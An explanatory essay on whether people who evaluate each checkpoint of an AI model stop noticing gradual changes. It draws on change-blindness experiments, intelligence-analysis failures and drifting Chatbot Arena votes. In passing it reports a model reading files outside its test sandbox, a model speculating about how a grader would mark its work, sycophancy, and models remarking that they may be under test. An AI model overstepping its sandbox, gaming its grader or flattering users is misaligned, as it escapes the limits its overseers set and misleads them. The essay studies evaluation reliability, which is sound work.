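# Do evaluators who see every checkpoint stop noticing how much an AI model has changed?

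## What it means to judge a model one checkpoint at a time

Developers train a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, in many small steps. Each step adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. Every so often the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint or, at some companies, a snapshot. A release is a copy that the developer makes available to people outside the company. Both are versions, meaning fixed copies that someone can judge now and, if the developer keeps them, again later.

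Checkpoints far outnumber releases. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence saves a checkpoint of its open language models at least every 1,000 training steps and published 267 for a single model, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026). Releases also come often, sometimes under the same product name. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness.

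People who judge these versions for a living therefore often see each one soon after the last, which may dull their sense of how much the model has changed. *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, makes a similar point in terms of test results, saying that progress has felt slower because releases are so frequent and each step is smaller. Psychologists use a related term, change blindness, for the failure to notice a large change that is obvious when before and after appear in direct succession. In slow change blindness, people miss the change because it is gradual, not because an interruption hides it. Applied to AI evaluators, the term conflates at least three different mistakes.

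### Who looks, and at what

OpenAI described four sources of information about a candidate model. Automatic tests score it on fixed sets of questions. Safety tests check whether it meets the standard required for launch. Experienced model designers hold long conversations with it, which the company calls "vibe checks". A small number of users try the new model while others keep the old one, and the company compares their reactions.

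Anthropic, the developer of Claude, works in a similar way and starts testing well before it has a finished candidate. The safety document released with Claude Opus 4.6, its *System Card* (2026), covers tests on several snapshots as well as on the final candidate. The *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes continuous testing throughout post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Experts read hundreds of transcripts of what the model did, and software generated and screened tens of thousands more.

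Staff also use unfinished models in their own work. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic used its snapshots extensively in-house and collected comments on their behaviour. Users of the earlier snapshots complained of excessive hedging and a colder tone. Several researchers also read machine-written summaries of training transcripts at many points during the run. Their most notable finding was that the model speculated more than earlier models about how a grader would mark its work, though Anthropic calls this comparison anecdotal.

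That kind of impression depends on someone remembering the earlier models. Scores are recorded, but old ones can mislead too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that readers should generally not compare its results with those in earlier cards, because the policies, graders and datasets used to produce them keep changing.

Outside testers see much less of a model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some now get days with a model instead of weeks, often through a connection shared with other testers that limits how much they can run. So they have had less chance to get used to a series of versions or to know it well. Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators, not its own tests, caught several recent incidents, including one in which Fable 5.1 read files outside its closed test environment. But that incident is better evidence of a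 gap in what the internal tests covered than of insiders overlooking a change, because the partner that caught it had built its own test environment and, when it searched its older records, found that Fable 5 had done the same thing.

Informal judgement is common outside the labs. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, most of them technical, and 82% had tested models on their own prompts or tasks. Comparing two models' answers side by side was among their most common methods. One practitioner interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) repeatedly ran the same kind of prompt and scored the answers in a huge spreadsheet, but conceded that the result still rested on "vibes".

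### Capability and character

Evaluators look for two sorts of change, and the first is in capability, meaning what a model can do. *ZGCM-1* (2026) tracked one model through mid-training, a stage between the first broad training on text and the final training that turns the model into an assistant. The model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 35.83% to 74.12% during that stage. The developers gave each checkpoint a short, standard round of extra training before testing it. The last checkpoint got three passes and the earlier ones got two, so a little of the gain may come from the additional pass.

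A model's character is its stable tendencies, such as how often it flatters users, refuses requests or accepts correction. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear) than Sonnet 4.6, but gave slightly more of what it calls "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Both models could presumably write either kind of reply, but they differ in how often they do so unprompted.

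A change in capability and a change in character can be hard to tell apart from a single conversation. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that keeps learning from its users. Its capability might change because it learns more about how to exploit software flaws. Or its character might change because it learns that people who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate reason, and so it refuses less. In both cases, an evaluator who asks for help with an attack would see the same thing, an assistant that helps when last month's version declined.

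### Adjacent and distant comparison

An evaluator can compare a model version with the one immediately before it (an adjacent comparison) or with one several steps or many months older (a distant comparison). The choice matters because small changes between versions can add up to a large one.

A formal definition makes the difficulty visible. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, describe a sequence of versions M₀, M₁, … , M_T, each made by changing the one before. They choose some measure B of behaviour, and say that a behavioural shift occurs at version t when

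|B(M_t) − B(M_{t−1})| > ε,

where ε is a threshold chosen for the purpose. In their example a medical chatbot tells users to seek urgent help, when they need it, 85% of the time in the first version, 90% in the second and 20% in the third. With ε at 10 percentage points, the first step does not count and the second plainly does. Now suppose a tendency grows by 4 points at each of nine steps. No step ever counts as a shift, though the tendency has grown by 36 points. Ciaperoni and colleagues also suggest statistical methods for finding the point in a sequence where behaviour changes, but a steady slope has no such point. A distant comparison would catch it at once.

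Outside researchers sometimes compare checkpoints from far apart in training. The speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, who had studied OpenAI's o3 model, describes comparing an early checkpoint with a late one while investigating how often models remark that they may be in a test.

However, the older version has to be a fair comparison. *EvoLM* (2025) compared checkpoints taken 20 and 40 billion tokens (word fragments) into a long training run with models that had completed a full training schedule on exactly those amounts. The checkpoints did worse on both general tasks and mathematical reasoning. Developers normally make the training adjustments smaller towards the end of a run, and a checkpoint from the middle has missed that stage. An evaluator who compares it with a finished model will therefore give the later training too much credit. Scores on individual tests in *ZGCM-1*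 also did not rise at every checkpoint, so comparing two adjacent checkpoints can even suggest the wrong direction of change.

### Three ways to misjudge a series

A judge's standard is how good an answer must be before the judge calls it acceptable, or how large a difference must be before the judge reports it. Sensitivity is how well the judge can tell two things apart, regardless of that standard.

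Suppose three judges each compare 100 pairs of answer sets. In 50 pairs, the two sets come from different versions of a model, and in the other 50, both come from the same version. The first judge reports a difference in 40 of the different-version pairs and, mistakenly, in 10 of the same-version pairs. The second reports 25 and 2. The second judge misses many more changes, but by the usual statistical measure the two are about equally sensitive, and the second wants more evidence before reporting a difference. A third judge, who reports 25 and 15, misses as many changes as the second but is much worse at telling the two kinds of pair apart, which shows only in the false alarms.

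Habituation means responding less to something after seeing it repeatedly. An evaluator who has read a thousand flattering replies may stop noticing the flattery, which is a loss of sensitivity, or may still notice it but no longer think it worth writing down, which is a change of standard.

Nadia, an invented evaluator, receives a new version of a model every week for ten weeks. Version 1 agrees with a user's false claim in 4 of every 100 test conversations, and each later version does so in 4 more, reaching 40 by version 10. Over the same period, the share of coding tasks the model can solve rises from 30% to 75%. Each week Nadia reads thirty conversations from the new version, compares them with the previous week's thirty and writes a note.

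In one scenario, she misses the change and writes "no difference" in nine notes in a row. Her judgment may still be sound. Between versions 4 and 5, the expected number of bad replies in thirty conversations rises from about five to six, while chance alone commonly moves the count by two. Version 1 would give her about one bad reply and version 10 about twelve. If she sees that difference immediately when shown the two sets without labels, then the weekly changes were too small to detect reliably in thirty conversations. To find out whether exposure had also made her less sensitive to change, someone would have to give much larger samples of the adjacent versions to her and to several colleagues who had not followed the series, and see whether the colleagues did better.

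In another scenario, Nadia notices every change but misremembers how the model started. She writes "slightly more eager to agree" in her notes nine times, and she is right each time. In week ten her manager asks how much the model has changed since version 1. She remembers version 1 as giving way in about a quarter of conversations, so she answers that the rate has risen by about 15 points, when the true increase is 36. An outsider could spot the error from her notes, because nine recorded increases do not fit such a small total. She could just as easily remember version 1 as better behaved than it was and exaggerate the change.

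Or she may see the steps and remember the start, while her standard moves with the models. In week two she sent version 2 back as too agreeable. In week ten she passes version 10, which is five times worse in that respect, because she now considers this a normal way for models to talk. Her standard for code moves the other way, and she rejects a program from version 3 that she had accepted in week three. An observer can detect this kind of shift when she judges unchanged material differently but still puts the versions in the right order. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found something like the coding case among members of the public, who grew harsher towards models that had not changed. A rising standard for quality is not evidence that people also grow more tolerant of a worsening character.

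In each case, Nadia might report that version 10 is normal. Her manager would need to know which mistake led to the report, because the remedies differ. Comparing version 1 with version 10 would reveal a change she missed or correct a false memory, but it would not settle whether 40 bad replies in 100 are too many.

### What evidence there is

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether evaluators inside AI companies lose track of gradual change. *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) comes closest. It set out to test whether users of an AI system could detect an unannounced change to the underlying model, but it did not study professional evaluators, and it compared an older model with a newer one rather than a long series. Chen and colleagues also say there is little evidence on how the people who judge AI change. Most data come from a single moment, from systems that were themselves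 changing, or from people who knew which system they were using.

Much of the evidence therefore has to come from elsewhere. Vision experiments have directly tested whether people notice gradual changes, but in pictures rather than conversations. Studies in which people judge the same thing twice are closer to an evaluator's work. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Participants did not know that one idea, written by humans, would appear both times. Its average rating rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so the group may not have drifted at all. But individuals' agreement with their own earlier ratings was only moderate, at 0.59 where 1 is perfect, and one person's rating had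 to move by about 4.4 points before the team could confidently treat the change as real. So when an expert judges a series of model versions, a change in their rating of a single item may be noise even when it looks large.

Company documents describe what evaluators look at but contain very little about how well they perceive it. In one exception, Anthropic asked one of its models to check a draft of the safety assessment for Opus 4.8 against internal discussions. The model found its own review of the equivalent assessment for Opus 4.7 and produced a very similar one, so Anthropic had to instruct it to avoid such material. Its verdict on one version had influenced its verdict on the next. This does not show that human reviewers do the same, though they also remember what they wrote last time.

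Insiders' accounts are mixed. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool, called Fable 5 the biggest step up he had felt since Opus 4.5 the previous November, in a comment quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He felt this jump despite regular contact with the models, although gradual exposure should matter least when a jump is large. Staff have also overestimated a change. In the first weeks of internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, some claimed that it had made major research contributions on its own, but these claims did not hold up when checked, according to a passage from Anthropic's system card quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*.

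## What gradual exposure does to noticing a change

Until 2000, every published demonstration of change blindness hid the change behind an interruption, such as a blink, a blank screen or a cut in a film. Most researchers assumed the interruption was necessary, because people should notice when only one thing changes in a picture that stays in view.

### Changes in full view

Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, tested this assumption with pairs of photographs that had one difference, either an object present in only one of them or a change in the colour of an object or area. One group watched 12-second films in which the first photograph dissolved smoothly into the second. Another group saw the first photograph for about 11 seconds, a grey screen for a quarter of a second, and then the second photograph. Both groups knew that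 something would change and what kind of change it would be. At the end they clicked where they thought it had happened.

For comparison, nine people saw the second photograph replace the first instantly, with no gap. Others saw only one photograph from each pair and guessed which part the experimenters might have altered.

| How the picture changed | Object changes located | Colour changes located |
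|---|---|---|
| Instant swap | 97% | 92% |
| Blank screen in between | 57% | 41% |
| Slow dissolve | 64% | 31% |
| No change seen, guess only | 16% | 20% |

People found nearly all the changes when they happened instantly and far fewer when they happened slowly in plain view. It is less clear whether the slow films were harder than the blank screen. With objects, people who watched the films did slightly better, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size. With colours they did worse, and the difference barely met the usual threshold for statistical reliability (p = 0.049, with twelve people in each group).

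Simons and colleagues suggest that viewers of the films noticed changes to objects more easily than changes to colour because a half-faded object, such as a transparent chimney, looks odd. The colour films are probably the closer parallel to a series of model versions, because a colour halfway between two others looks ordinary, and most of the versions would pass for a normal assistant if seen alone.

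The percentages also include lucky clicks. If people who missed a colour change guessed as well as the guessing group, people actually saw only about 14% of the slow colour changes, compared with about 26% of those made across a blank screen. In the films, neither the size of the altered area nor the strength of the colour change predicted whether people would locate the change.

Yet someone who happened to be looking at the right part of the picture could see it changing. Simons and colleagues suspect that viewers of the films expected any visible change to attract their attention, so they did not try to memorise the original picture. People who knew that the screen would go blank had to memorise it.

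Partway through a pilot study session, one subject realised on her own that the changes were not drawing her attention. She began to study the picture at the start of each film, close her eyes until the end, and then look for a difference from what she remembered. This replaced comparisons between adjacent frames, many times a second, with one comparison between the first picture and the last. Simons and colleagues mention her only in a footnote and give no score, so her case illustrates the method but is not evidence that it works.

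Another, simpler reason slow changes are hard to see is that there is less difference between one glance and the next. The images before and after the blank screen differ by the whole change, but images a second apart in a 12-second film differ by only a twelfth of it. Nadia, the invented evaluator, had the same difficulty with her weekly versions, and would have had it even with perfect attention and memory.

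Later work has confirmed that people miss slow changes of colour, often at higher rates. Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*, showed each of 923 people online one 20-second cartoon scene. A large central area, such as a car or a wall, changed colour over 16 seconds. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed any changes, only 12% mentioned it. The same people reported 44% of the smaller changes that took one second each, so most of them were presumably paying some attention. In the three films that worked best, nobody reported a slow shift from yellow to orange, but nearly 80% of another group reported the same shift when it happened quickly.

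Practice did not help in a second experiment, in which 132 people each watched five films and could report changes after every one. Four people noticed a slow change, and none noticed more than one. However, nobody had told them what they were missing. Frey and colleagues mention a 2006 study by David and colleagues in which people did detect more slow changes in later trials. That study also used faces that gradually changed expression, and viewers detected only about 15% of those changes, so people also miss slow changes in details they have reason to care about.

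### What people remember of the beginning

Someone who misses a gradual change may not notice it afterwards either. In *Sustained change blindness to incremental scene rotation*, Hollingworth and Henderson (2004) rotated a scene in small steps, and viewers failed to notice. But when the scene jumped back to the first view in a single step, the same viewers reliably noticed, because they had come to remember the rotated view as how the scene looked. Hollingworth and Henderson concluded that visual memory keeps up with a changing scene even when the person is unaware of the change.

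The same thing could happen to Nadia if someone slipped a few conversations from version 1 into her pile in week ten. She might find them strikingly blunt, even though she had noticed nothing unusual in any of the nine version changes since then.

That result doesn't show what happens to the memory of the earlier view. In a second 2024 paper, *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, Frey, Koenig and colleagues tested what people still knew about a slowly changing colour just after it disappeared. As soon as the film ended, they covered the picture with either a plain grey patch or a busy cartoon. The cartoon was meant to erase the detailed visual memory that lasts for a moment after an image disappears. Viewers then saw a comparison colour and said whether it matched the one shown just before the cover.

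After the grey patch, people accepted the film's final colour more often than its first. They remembered the recent past fairly exactly. After the cartoon, they accepted the first and final colours about equally often, but were less willing to accept a very different colour from the other side of the colour wheel. They still remembered something like "yellow or orange", which fitted the whole film.

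A further experiment supports this reading. Frey and colleagues showed films in which the colour stayed the same throughout. After the cartoon, people accepted a similar but unseen colour about as often as the true one. One weak point is that the contrast between the two kinds of cover was statistically reliable in the first experiment but not in the second, which was twice as large.

When something changes slowly, people seem to keep a precise memory only of its recent states, and their longer-lasting memory is too coarse to tell the beginning from the end. In the second experiment, 96.6% of the 417 people did not report the slow change, even though they had just answered a question about the area that changed.

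The larger study by Frey and colleagues counts against their prediction that people will notice a slow change if it is large enough for even a coarse memory to register. Some of its films went from purple to orange or from blue to yellow. People noticed these wide changes more often than the narrow ones, but only about a quarter reported the change from blue to yellow, which had the highest rate. A memory that can tell orange from purple should be good enough to tell yellow from blue, so coarse memory is probably not the whole explanation. Most viewers had probably never compared the end with the beginning.

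What would help an evaluator depends on which of the two explanations is right. If she never thinks to compare versions, asking her how the current one differs from the one she saw in spring would help her notice at least the large differences. If her memory is too coarse, the question will not help with subtler changes, and she will need the old answers in front of her.

People who did report the purple-to-orange change often mentioned pink, which the picture passed through on the way. The change may have been easier to notice once the colour had a new name. Nobody has tested whether evaluators likewise notice a drift once they would call a model's answers "flattering" instead of "polite".

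### Seeing the recent past

The newest explanation is serial dependence, a bias that makes things look more like similar things seen recently, so people partly see a changing object as it was a little while ago. Frey and Whitney (2026), in *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, looked for this bias by showing people a cartoon couch that gradually changed hue for up to 40 seconds. Each person watched once, for a random length of time, and then picked the couch's colour from a colour wheel. The researchers combined roughly 200 answers to estimate what people perceived at each stage.

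In the experiment that kept the couch on screen while people prepared to answer, 78% said they had noticed no change. Their chosen colours lagged about 18 degrees behind the true hue on average, and the lag grew as the couch's colour moved further from the original. People who had watched for the full 40 seconds tended to choose a colour the couch had shown about 27 seconds earlier, compared with about 13 seconds in another version of the experiment.

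The growing lag is hard to reconcile with Hollingworth and Henderson's explanation. Frey and Whitney argue that if memory simply kept up with the scene, the error should stay small and roughly constant. The observation that viewers notice a sudden return to the first view still stands, but a strong pull towards the recent past could also explain it.

Frey and Whitney then replaced the couch, at the last moment, with a boat of the same colour. The average error fell to about 6 degrees, which suggests that the pull is tied to a particular object, not just a habit of answering cautiously. The share of people who reported noticing a change rose to 53%, although some of them may have meant the switch to the boat.

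An expert may not be able to avoid the effect by trying harder. Twelve people in a laboratory did the task many times, knowing that the colour would change, and their answers still lagged behind the true colour. Their lag appeared smaller than in the other experiment, though the two experiments measured colour on different scales. Other research on serial dependence has found that paying closer attention makes the pull stronger. Frey and Whitney therefore suggest that their viewers may have missed the change because they were attending to it. They present serial dependence as one possible cause of slow change blindness, so the memory explanations also remain possible.

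The pull affects judgments of faces as well as colours. In earlier work that Frey and Whitney review, people who had watched a face grow gradually older underestimated its final age, and people who had watched it grow younger overestimated it.

### When the first impression is poor

In 1964, Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter studied a related question, how long a wrong first impression lasts as the evidence improves. They projected out-of-focus slides of everyday objects and sharpened them gradually over 13, 35 or 122 seconds. Each slide stopped while still somewhat blurred, and the viewers then said what it showed. The blurrier the slide had been at the start, the less likely people were to recognise it at the end, even though the final image was the same. In another experiment, people who saw pictures go from extreme to moderate blur did far worse than people who saw them go the other way.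 Bruner and Potter thought that people form a guess from the poor image and keep it until something plainly contradicts it.

*Object Recognition's Garden Path* (Rohrlich, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports the same effect with blurred pictures. Forty students saw line drawings in up to five steps of increasing sharpness, and those who started with blurrier versions recognised fewer objects. The effect persisted even when up to seven other pictures, and up to 105 seconds, separated one version from the next. But it was much weaker when the researchers turned the drawings into coarse blocks instead of blurring them. Other teams, using drawings broken into fragments, had eliminated the effect by adding a short pause or a simple task between steps.

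People do not seem to cling to an answer just because they have given it. Students who had written down a wrong guess were right at the next step 44% of the time, compared with 43% for students who had written nothing. Rohrlich and colleagues think the error starts earlier, in how people divide the image into parts. Many students saw a drawing of two suitcases as a camera, with the smaller suitcase as its lens, and searching for a better name would not help until they saw two objects.

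Adults may sometimes be able to correct for what they have already seen. Bernstein, Loftus and Meltzoff (2005), in *Object identification in preschool children and adults*, found the effect of a poor first view in both children and adults. In a second experiment, they compared when people recognised an unknown object as it became clearer with when they lost sight of a known object as it became less clear. Children claimed to see the known objects for longer than they should have. The adults did not, and several said they had tried to judge the picture as if they did not know what it was. The experiment included only twelve adults, so it is weak evidence that deliberate effort can help, and not enough to rely on.

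In these experiments, the object stays the same while the evidence about it improves, but an evaluator of a series of models sees the object itself change. The two situations are most alike when a tendency is faint at first. An evaluator might attribute an early checkpoint's agreement with a false claim to clumsiness, which is common at that stage, and keep explaining such agreement that way in later versions that are no longer clumsy.

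### The analyst and the previous day's reports

In 1967, Gerald Fisher devised a series of drawings in which the figure of a man turns almost imperceptibly into that of a woman. People who see only a certain drawing from the middle are equally likely to see a man or a woman. But when people go through the series from the man's end, their first impression persists, and they still see a man long after a newcomer would see a woman. The reverse happens to people who start from the other end.

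*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of articles written for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, uses Fisher's drawings and Bruner and Potter's slides to explain why analysts miss gradual developments. In the chapter *Perception*, Heuer argues that people fit new information into the picture they already have. Analysts receive reports a few at a time, and no single report is enough to overturn an established view, although all of them together might be. Heuer adds that an analyst new to a country sometimes sees what colleagues have overlooked for ten years.

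His main example is a review of how American intelligence agencies performed before the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. The analysts said they had often worked from whatever arrived that day, "hastily comparing it with material received the previous day". They then produced reports in assembly-line fashion, without systematically reviewing the accumulated evidence.

These analysts did adjacent comparison for a living. Unlike the people who watched the couch, they were specialists who read text over a long period and kept files, and in those respects they resemble model evaluators more than any experimental subject does. But the evidence about them is loose, because the review was written after a known failure and relied on the analysts' own accounts. It does not show whether they would have reached a different conclusion by reading everything together, or how often the same routine had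 worked before.

Heuer was cautious about applying Bruner and Potter's experiment to analysts. He says that if its results generalise to them, an analyst who starts early is at a disadvantage. In his preface he writes that he chose the experiments that seemed most relevant to intelligence work, and that psychologists may complain of oversimplification.

The slow films and Fisher's drawings may show different problems. People who watched the slow films did not see that anything had changed, while Fisher's viewers might have been able to describe every altered line and still have called the figure a man. The film viewers needed to see the old picture beside the new one, and Fisher's viewers to reconsider what the new one was. Reconsidering is closer to Heuer's advice that agencies should periodically re-examine important questions from the ground up. Heuer also notes that once an analyst has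 put an assessment in writing, both the analyst and the agency have an interest in defending it, a pressure that perception experiments don't include.

### From seconds to months

The slow-change experiments lasted seconds, but a series of model versions can take months, which is too long for two of the explanations. Frey and Whitney's results suggest that what people see is biased toward what they saw in about the last 20 seconds, and the precise kind of visual memory is also short-lived. Neither can explain why Nadia would miss a change between the version she read last week and the one she is reading today. They could only affect how she reads consecutive conversations in a single sitting, and these experiments did not involve reading.

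The longer interval may even make Nadia's task harder. People watching a film can compare what they see with a precise memory of a moment ago, but after a week Nadia has only a coarse memory of the previous version and of version 1. If she puts last week's conversations beside this week's, she can compare those two versions directly, but she still has to rely on memory to compare this week's version with version 1.

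Evaluators also never see a model as it changes. They see one version, do something else, and then see another. Their situation is closer to Fisher's separate drawings or Hollingworth and Henderson's small rotations than to a smooth dissolve. Those two findings are therefore better guides to model evaluation than the 12-second films, although responses to the films were measured more thoroughly.

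A model's answers vary by chance, as Nadia's weekly samples did, while a photograph stays the same. This variation makes gradual change harder to spot in text than in pictures, independently of any limits on perception. But an evaluator can search text and count things in it. Someone who suspects that a model has begun to praise every question can check how often it does so in old and new transcripts, whereas the people watching the couch could only look.

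The participants were mostly students and paid volunteers who had no experience with the material and nothing at stake. Experts might do better because they know which differences matter. Knowing that something will change is not enough, since viewers in the study by Simons and colleagues missed most of the slow colour changes even when told exactly what kind of change to look for. But none of these experiments tested people on slow changes in a subject they knew well, so we don't know how much expertise would help, if at all.

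Written scores offer stronger protection than expertise. If a company uses the same test to measure how often each version agrees with false claims, a graph of the scores will show the trend even if no evaluator notices it. Scores only protect against missing changes in what the company chose to measure, and that protection can be lost when the tests change. OpenAI, for example, warns that its published results are not generally comparable from one system card to the next. Evaluators' impressions, and so the findings about unaided perception, matter most for tendencies that no test yet covers.

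The best-supported finding is that people can follow a series of small changes, even while looking for them, and end up far from where they started without realising it. Direct comparison helped in these experiments. Viewers located more than nine in ten changes when one picture instantly replaced the other, and they noticed when a rotated scene jumped back. Neither result seems specific to vision, and the first arises partly because small changes add up. It is therefore reasonable to expect both in model evaluation, provided that the old and new samples are large enough to show the difference.

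It is less certain that following the series makes an evaluator worse at noticing change than a colleague who saw only the first and last versions. The only direct comparison is between the slow films and the blank screen. People who watched the films did worse with colours, by a narrow statistical margin, and no worse with objects. The blurred slides and Fisher's drawings support a narrower claim, that earlier views can make people slower than a newcomer to recognise what is in front of them now. That is a reason to bring in fresh evaluators, but the longest gap over which Rohrlich and colleagues showed the effect was under two minutes, and Heuer gives no figures for Fisher's drawings. An evaluator who has followed a model for months may well be slow to describe it in new terms, apart from any shift in what she is prepared to accept. None of these experiments measured whether she would also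 be worse at telling the first version from the latest with both in front of her.

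## How an evaluator's standard moves while the model stays the same

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare AI models. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two models side by side, and votes that the left answer is better, the right answer is better, they are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

Many of the models on the site were fixed versions, either dated copies that a developer had promised not to change or models whose weights anyone could download, so voters could compare the same two versions again months later. Chen and colleagues collected 1,260,967 votes cast on 2,231 such pairs between May 2023 and August 2024, and found that voters became steadily harder to please.

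### The same pairs, month after month

The site kept adding better models and retiring old ones, so an average over all votes would mix changes in the models with changes in the voters. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues compared each pair only with itself. Their statistical model gives every pair its own level, called a fixed effect, which absorbs how good the two versions are. It then estimates one monthly change, β, from all the pairs together:

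chance of a "both are bad" vote = level for that pair + β × months since May 2023

They estimated β at 1.71 percentage points a month, on an average rejection rate of 17.1%. Most pairs had votes for only a few months, so the estimate comes from many short, overlapping runs. Fourteen pairs had at least fifty votes in both 2023 and 2024, so the two years can be compared directly, without statistical modelling. The rejection rate rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

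Chen and colleagues then narrowed the comparison in several ways, each meant to rule out another cause.

| Votes compared | Cause it addresses | Change in "both are bad", points per month |
|---|---|---|
| All unchanged pairs | | +1.71 |
| Easy English prompts, one question each | Harder questions | +1.30 |
| Versions whose answers kept a stable length | Altered settings | +1.16 |
| Votes between one edit to the voting page and the next | Changes to the site | +1.03 |
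| Same voter, followed for at least a month | Different voters | +1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair again | Different voters | +2.30 |

The rise appears in every row, but the headline figure of 1.71 points a month may be too high, because a company can run a fixed version with new hidden instructions or a different length limit. Only eight of the 40 versions that Chen and colleagues checked had answers of stable length. The trend is smaller for those eight, though they also cover different months and opponents. One point a month is a safer figure.

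The more serious rival explanation is that the questions became harder, which is difficult to check because the records contain labels for each prompt but not its text. The recorded features account for only about 2% of the variation in votes. By one calculation, the trend would disappear if a full description of the prompts could account for 23%. That is much higher but not implausible, since a question that is too hard for both models will usually produce two bad answers. Comparing votes on identical prompts would settle the question, but the subset of frequently repeated prompts was too small to give a clear answer.

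Professional evaluators could make the same change without noticing. An evaluator who moves to harder problems as the models improve will see about as many failures as before, even if her standard for an answer stays the same.

### Harsher, but no worse at choosing

Chen and colleagues describe a vote with a simple model. The voter sees two answers of quality q₁ and q₂ and has a standard, r. She presses "both are bad" when even the better answer falls short:

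max(q₁, q₂) < r

Suppose an evaluator compares two answers and rejects both if neither meets her standard. Otherwise she picks the better one. If she would give the answers 6 and 7 out of 10, she votes for the second when her standard is 5. When her standard is 8, she rejects both, though she still thinks the second is better.

The votes fit this account. The extra rejections replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ties stayed the same. When voters chose a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no trend over the year. That result is uncertain by about two points either way, while rejections of the same pairs rose by about 14 points over the same period. The stronger model's share fell in the first months of the data, when there were few votes and few models, so the evidence for a stable ranking comes from 2024.

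If voters had become less able to tell good answers from bad, the stronger model's share would have moved towards half. Arena voters therefore seem to have made the same mistake as Nadia, the invented evaluator, in her third scenario, where she ranks the versions correctly but rejects what she once accepted.

A voter may also reject more answers without raising her standard, because she has learned to read more closely. Someone who has learned to spot invented references, for example, will find more faults in the same answer. Chen and colleagues cannot separate these two causes, but suggest doing so with answers whose flaws are already known. We might also expect closer reading to make voters better at picking the stronger model. That did not happen in 2024, so the votes are slight evidence for a rising standard. The difference matters to a company reviewing its old evaluations, because the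 old verdicts were right by the standard of their time if the standard rose, but missed existing faults if voters have since learned to read more closely.

### How progress disappears from the verdicts

The models on Arena improved a great deal over these fifteen months. A model picked at random from the August 2024 contests would be expected to score about 78% against one picked from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of contests in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

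The rejection rate alone suggested that nothing had improved. But for a fixed pair, the rate had risen by 17.8 points over the same period. Subtracting that from 20.6% suggests that voters with May 2023 standards would have rejected only about 3% of the August contests. This estimate is crude because it assumes the same shift for every pair, but it gives an idea of how much improvement can be missed when standards rise.

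An evaluator who asks each week whether the new version is good enough may reject one answer in five all year, even as the model improves, because her standard rises with it. She may then tell her manager, honestly, that the model fails as often as ever. She would notice the improvement if she compared the new answers with those of a much older version and asked which were better.

The same effect makes an unchanged product seem to decline. Before any correction, 17 of the 18 fixed versions with the most votes appeared to be getting worse.

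### Why a newcomer is no substitute for an old standard

People who started voting later had a higher standard from their first vote. Those who first voted in August 2024 were 11.6 points more likely to reject a given pair on that vote than those who first voted in May 2023. This difference is about two-thirds of the rise among all voters.

Chen and colleagues explain this with a theory from a 1964 book by the psychologist Harry Helson. Helson held that people judge a thing against an adaptation level, a reference point that pools their experience of similar things. For AI, that experience would include every assistant a person has used, not just those on Arena. As assistants improve, the reference point rises and an old answer looks worse. Someone who first used Arena in 2024 had probably already used better models elsewhere.

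A reference point built from long experience should barely move after one more encounter. Arena is a good place to test this because the site chooses which models voters see. Voters who had just seen a strong model were no harsher in their next vote, and when Chen and colleagues compared votes by the same person, the next vote was very slightly milder. The order in which an evaluator reads two versions in one afternoon may therefore affect her standard less than the models she has been using all year.

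But the data do not prove that better models caused the harsher votes. The average quality of models on Arena rose almost steadily over those months, so anything else that grew over the same period, such as public criticism of AI, would fit the data equally well. Later newcomers may also have differed from earlier ones. Voters were identified by network address, which a household or an office could share. The immediate change in rejections also varied when a new best model arrived. Rejections rose by 5 points when one version of GPT-4o appeared and fell by 1.3 points when a version of GPT-4 Turbo did.

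The finding about newcomers implies a limit on what a fresh evaluator can offer a company. The blurred pictures and Fisher's drawings suggest that she may recognise what is in front of her sooner than a colleague who has followed the whole series. But she will not judge it by the standard of two years ago, because she has lived through the same two years of AI products. Staff who use unreleased models may even have a higher standard than the public, although nobody has measured this.

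### Using unchanged models to correct the drift

If everyone's standard moves in the same way, the size of the shift can be estimated from judgements of unchanged models. Chen and colleagues tested this on the 18 versions with the most votes. For each version, they estimated the monthly change in rejections using only pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that change from the votes on its own pairs. This reduced the average trend from +1.40 points a month to +0.19. Three versions still appeared to get worse and one appeared to improve.

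Nadia could measure how much her standard has moved by judging a frozen reference, an old version kept unchanged, without knowing which answers come from it. Suppose she rejects 20% of version 1's answers in week one and 20% of version 10's in week ten. If she rejects 20% of the reference's answers in week one and 27% in week ten, her standard has become stricter by about 7 points. By her week-one standard, she would have rejected only about 13% of version 10's answers.

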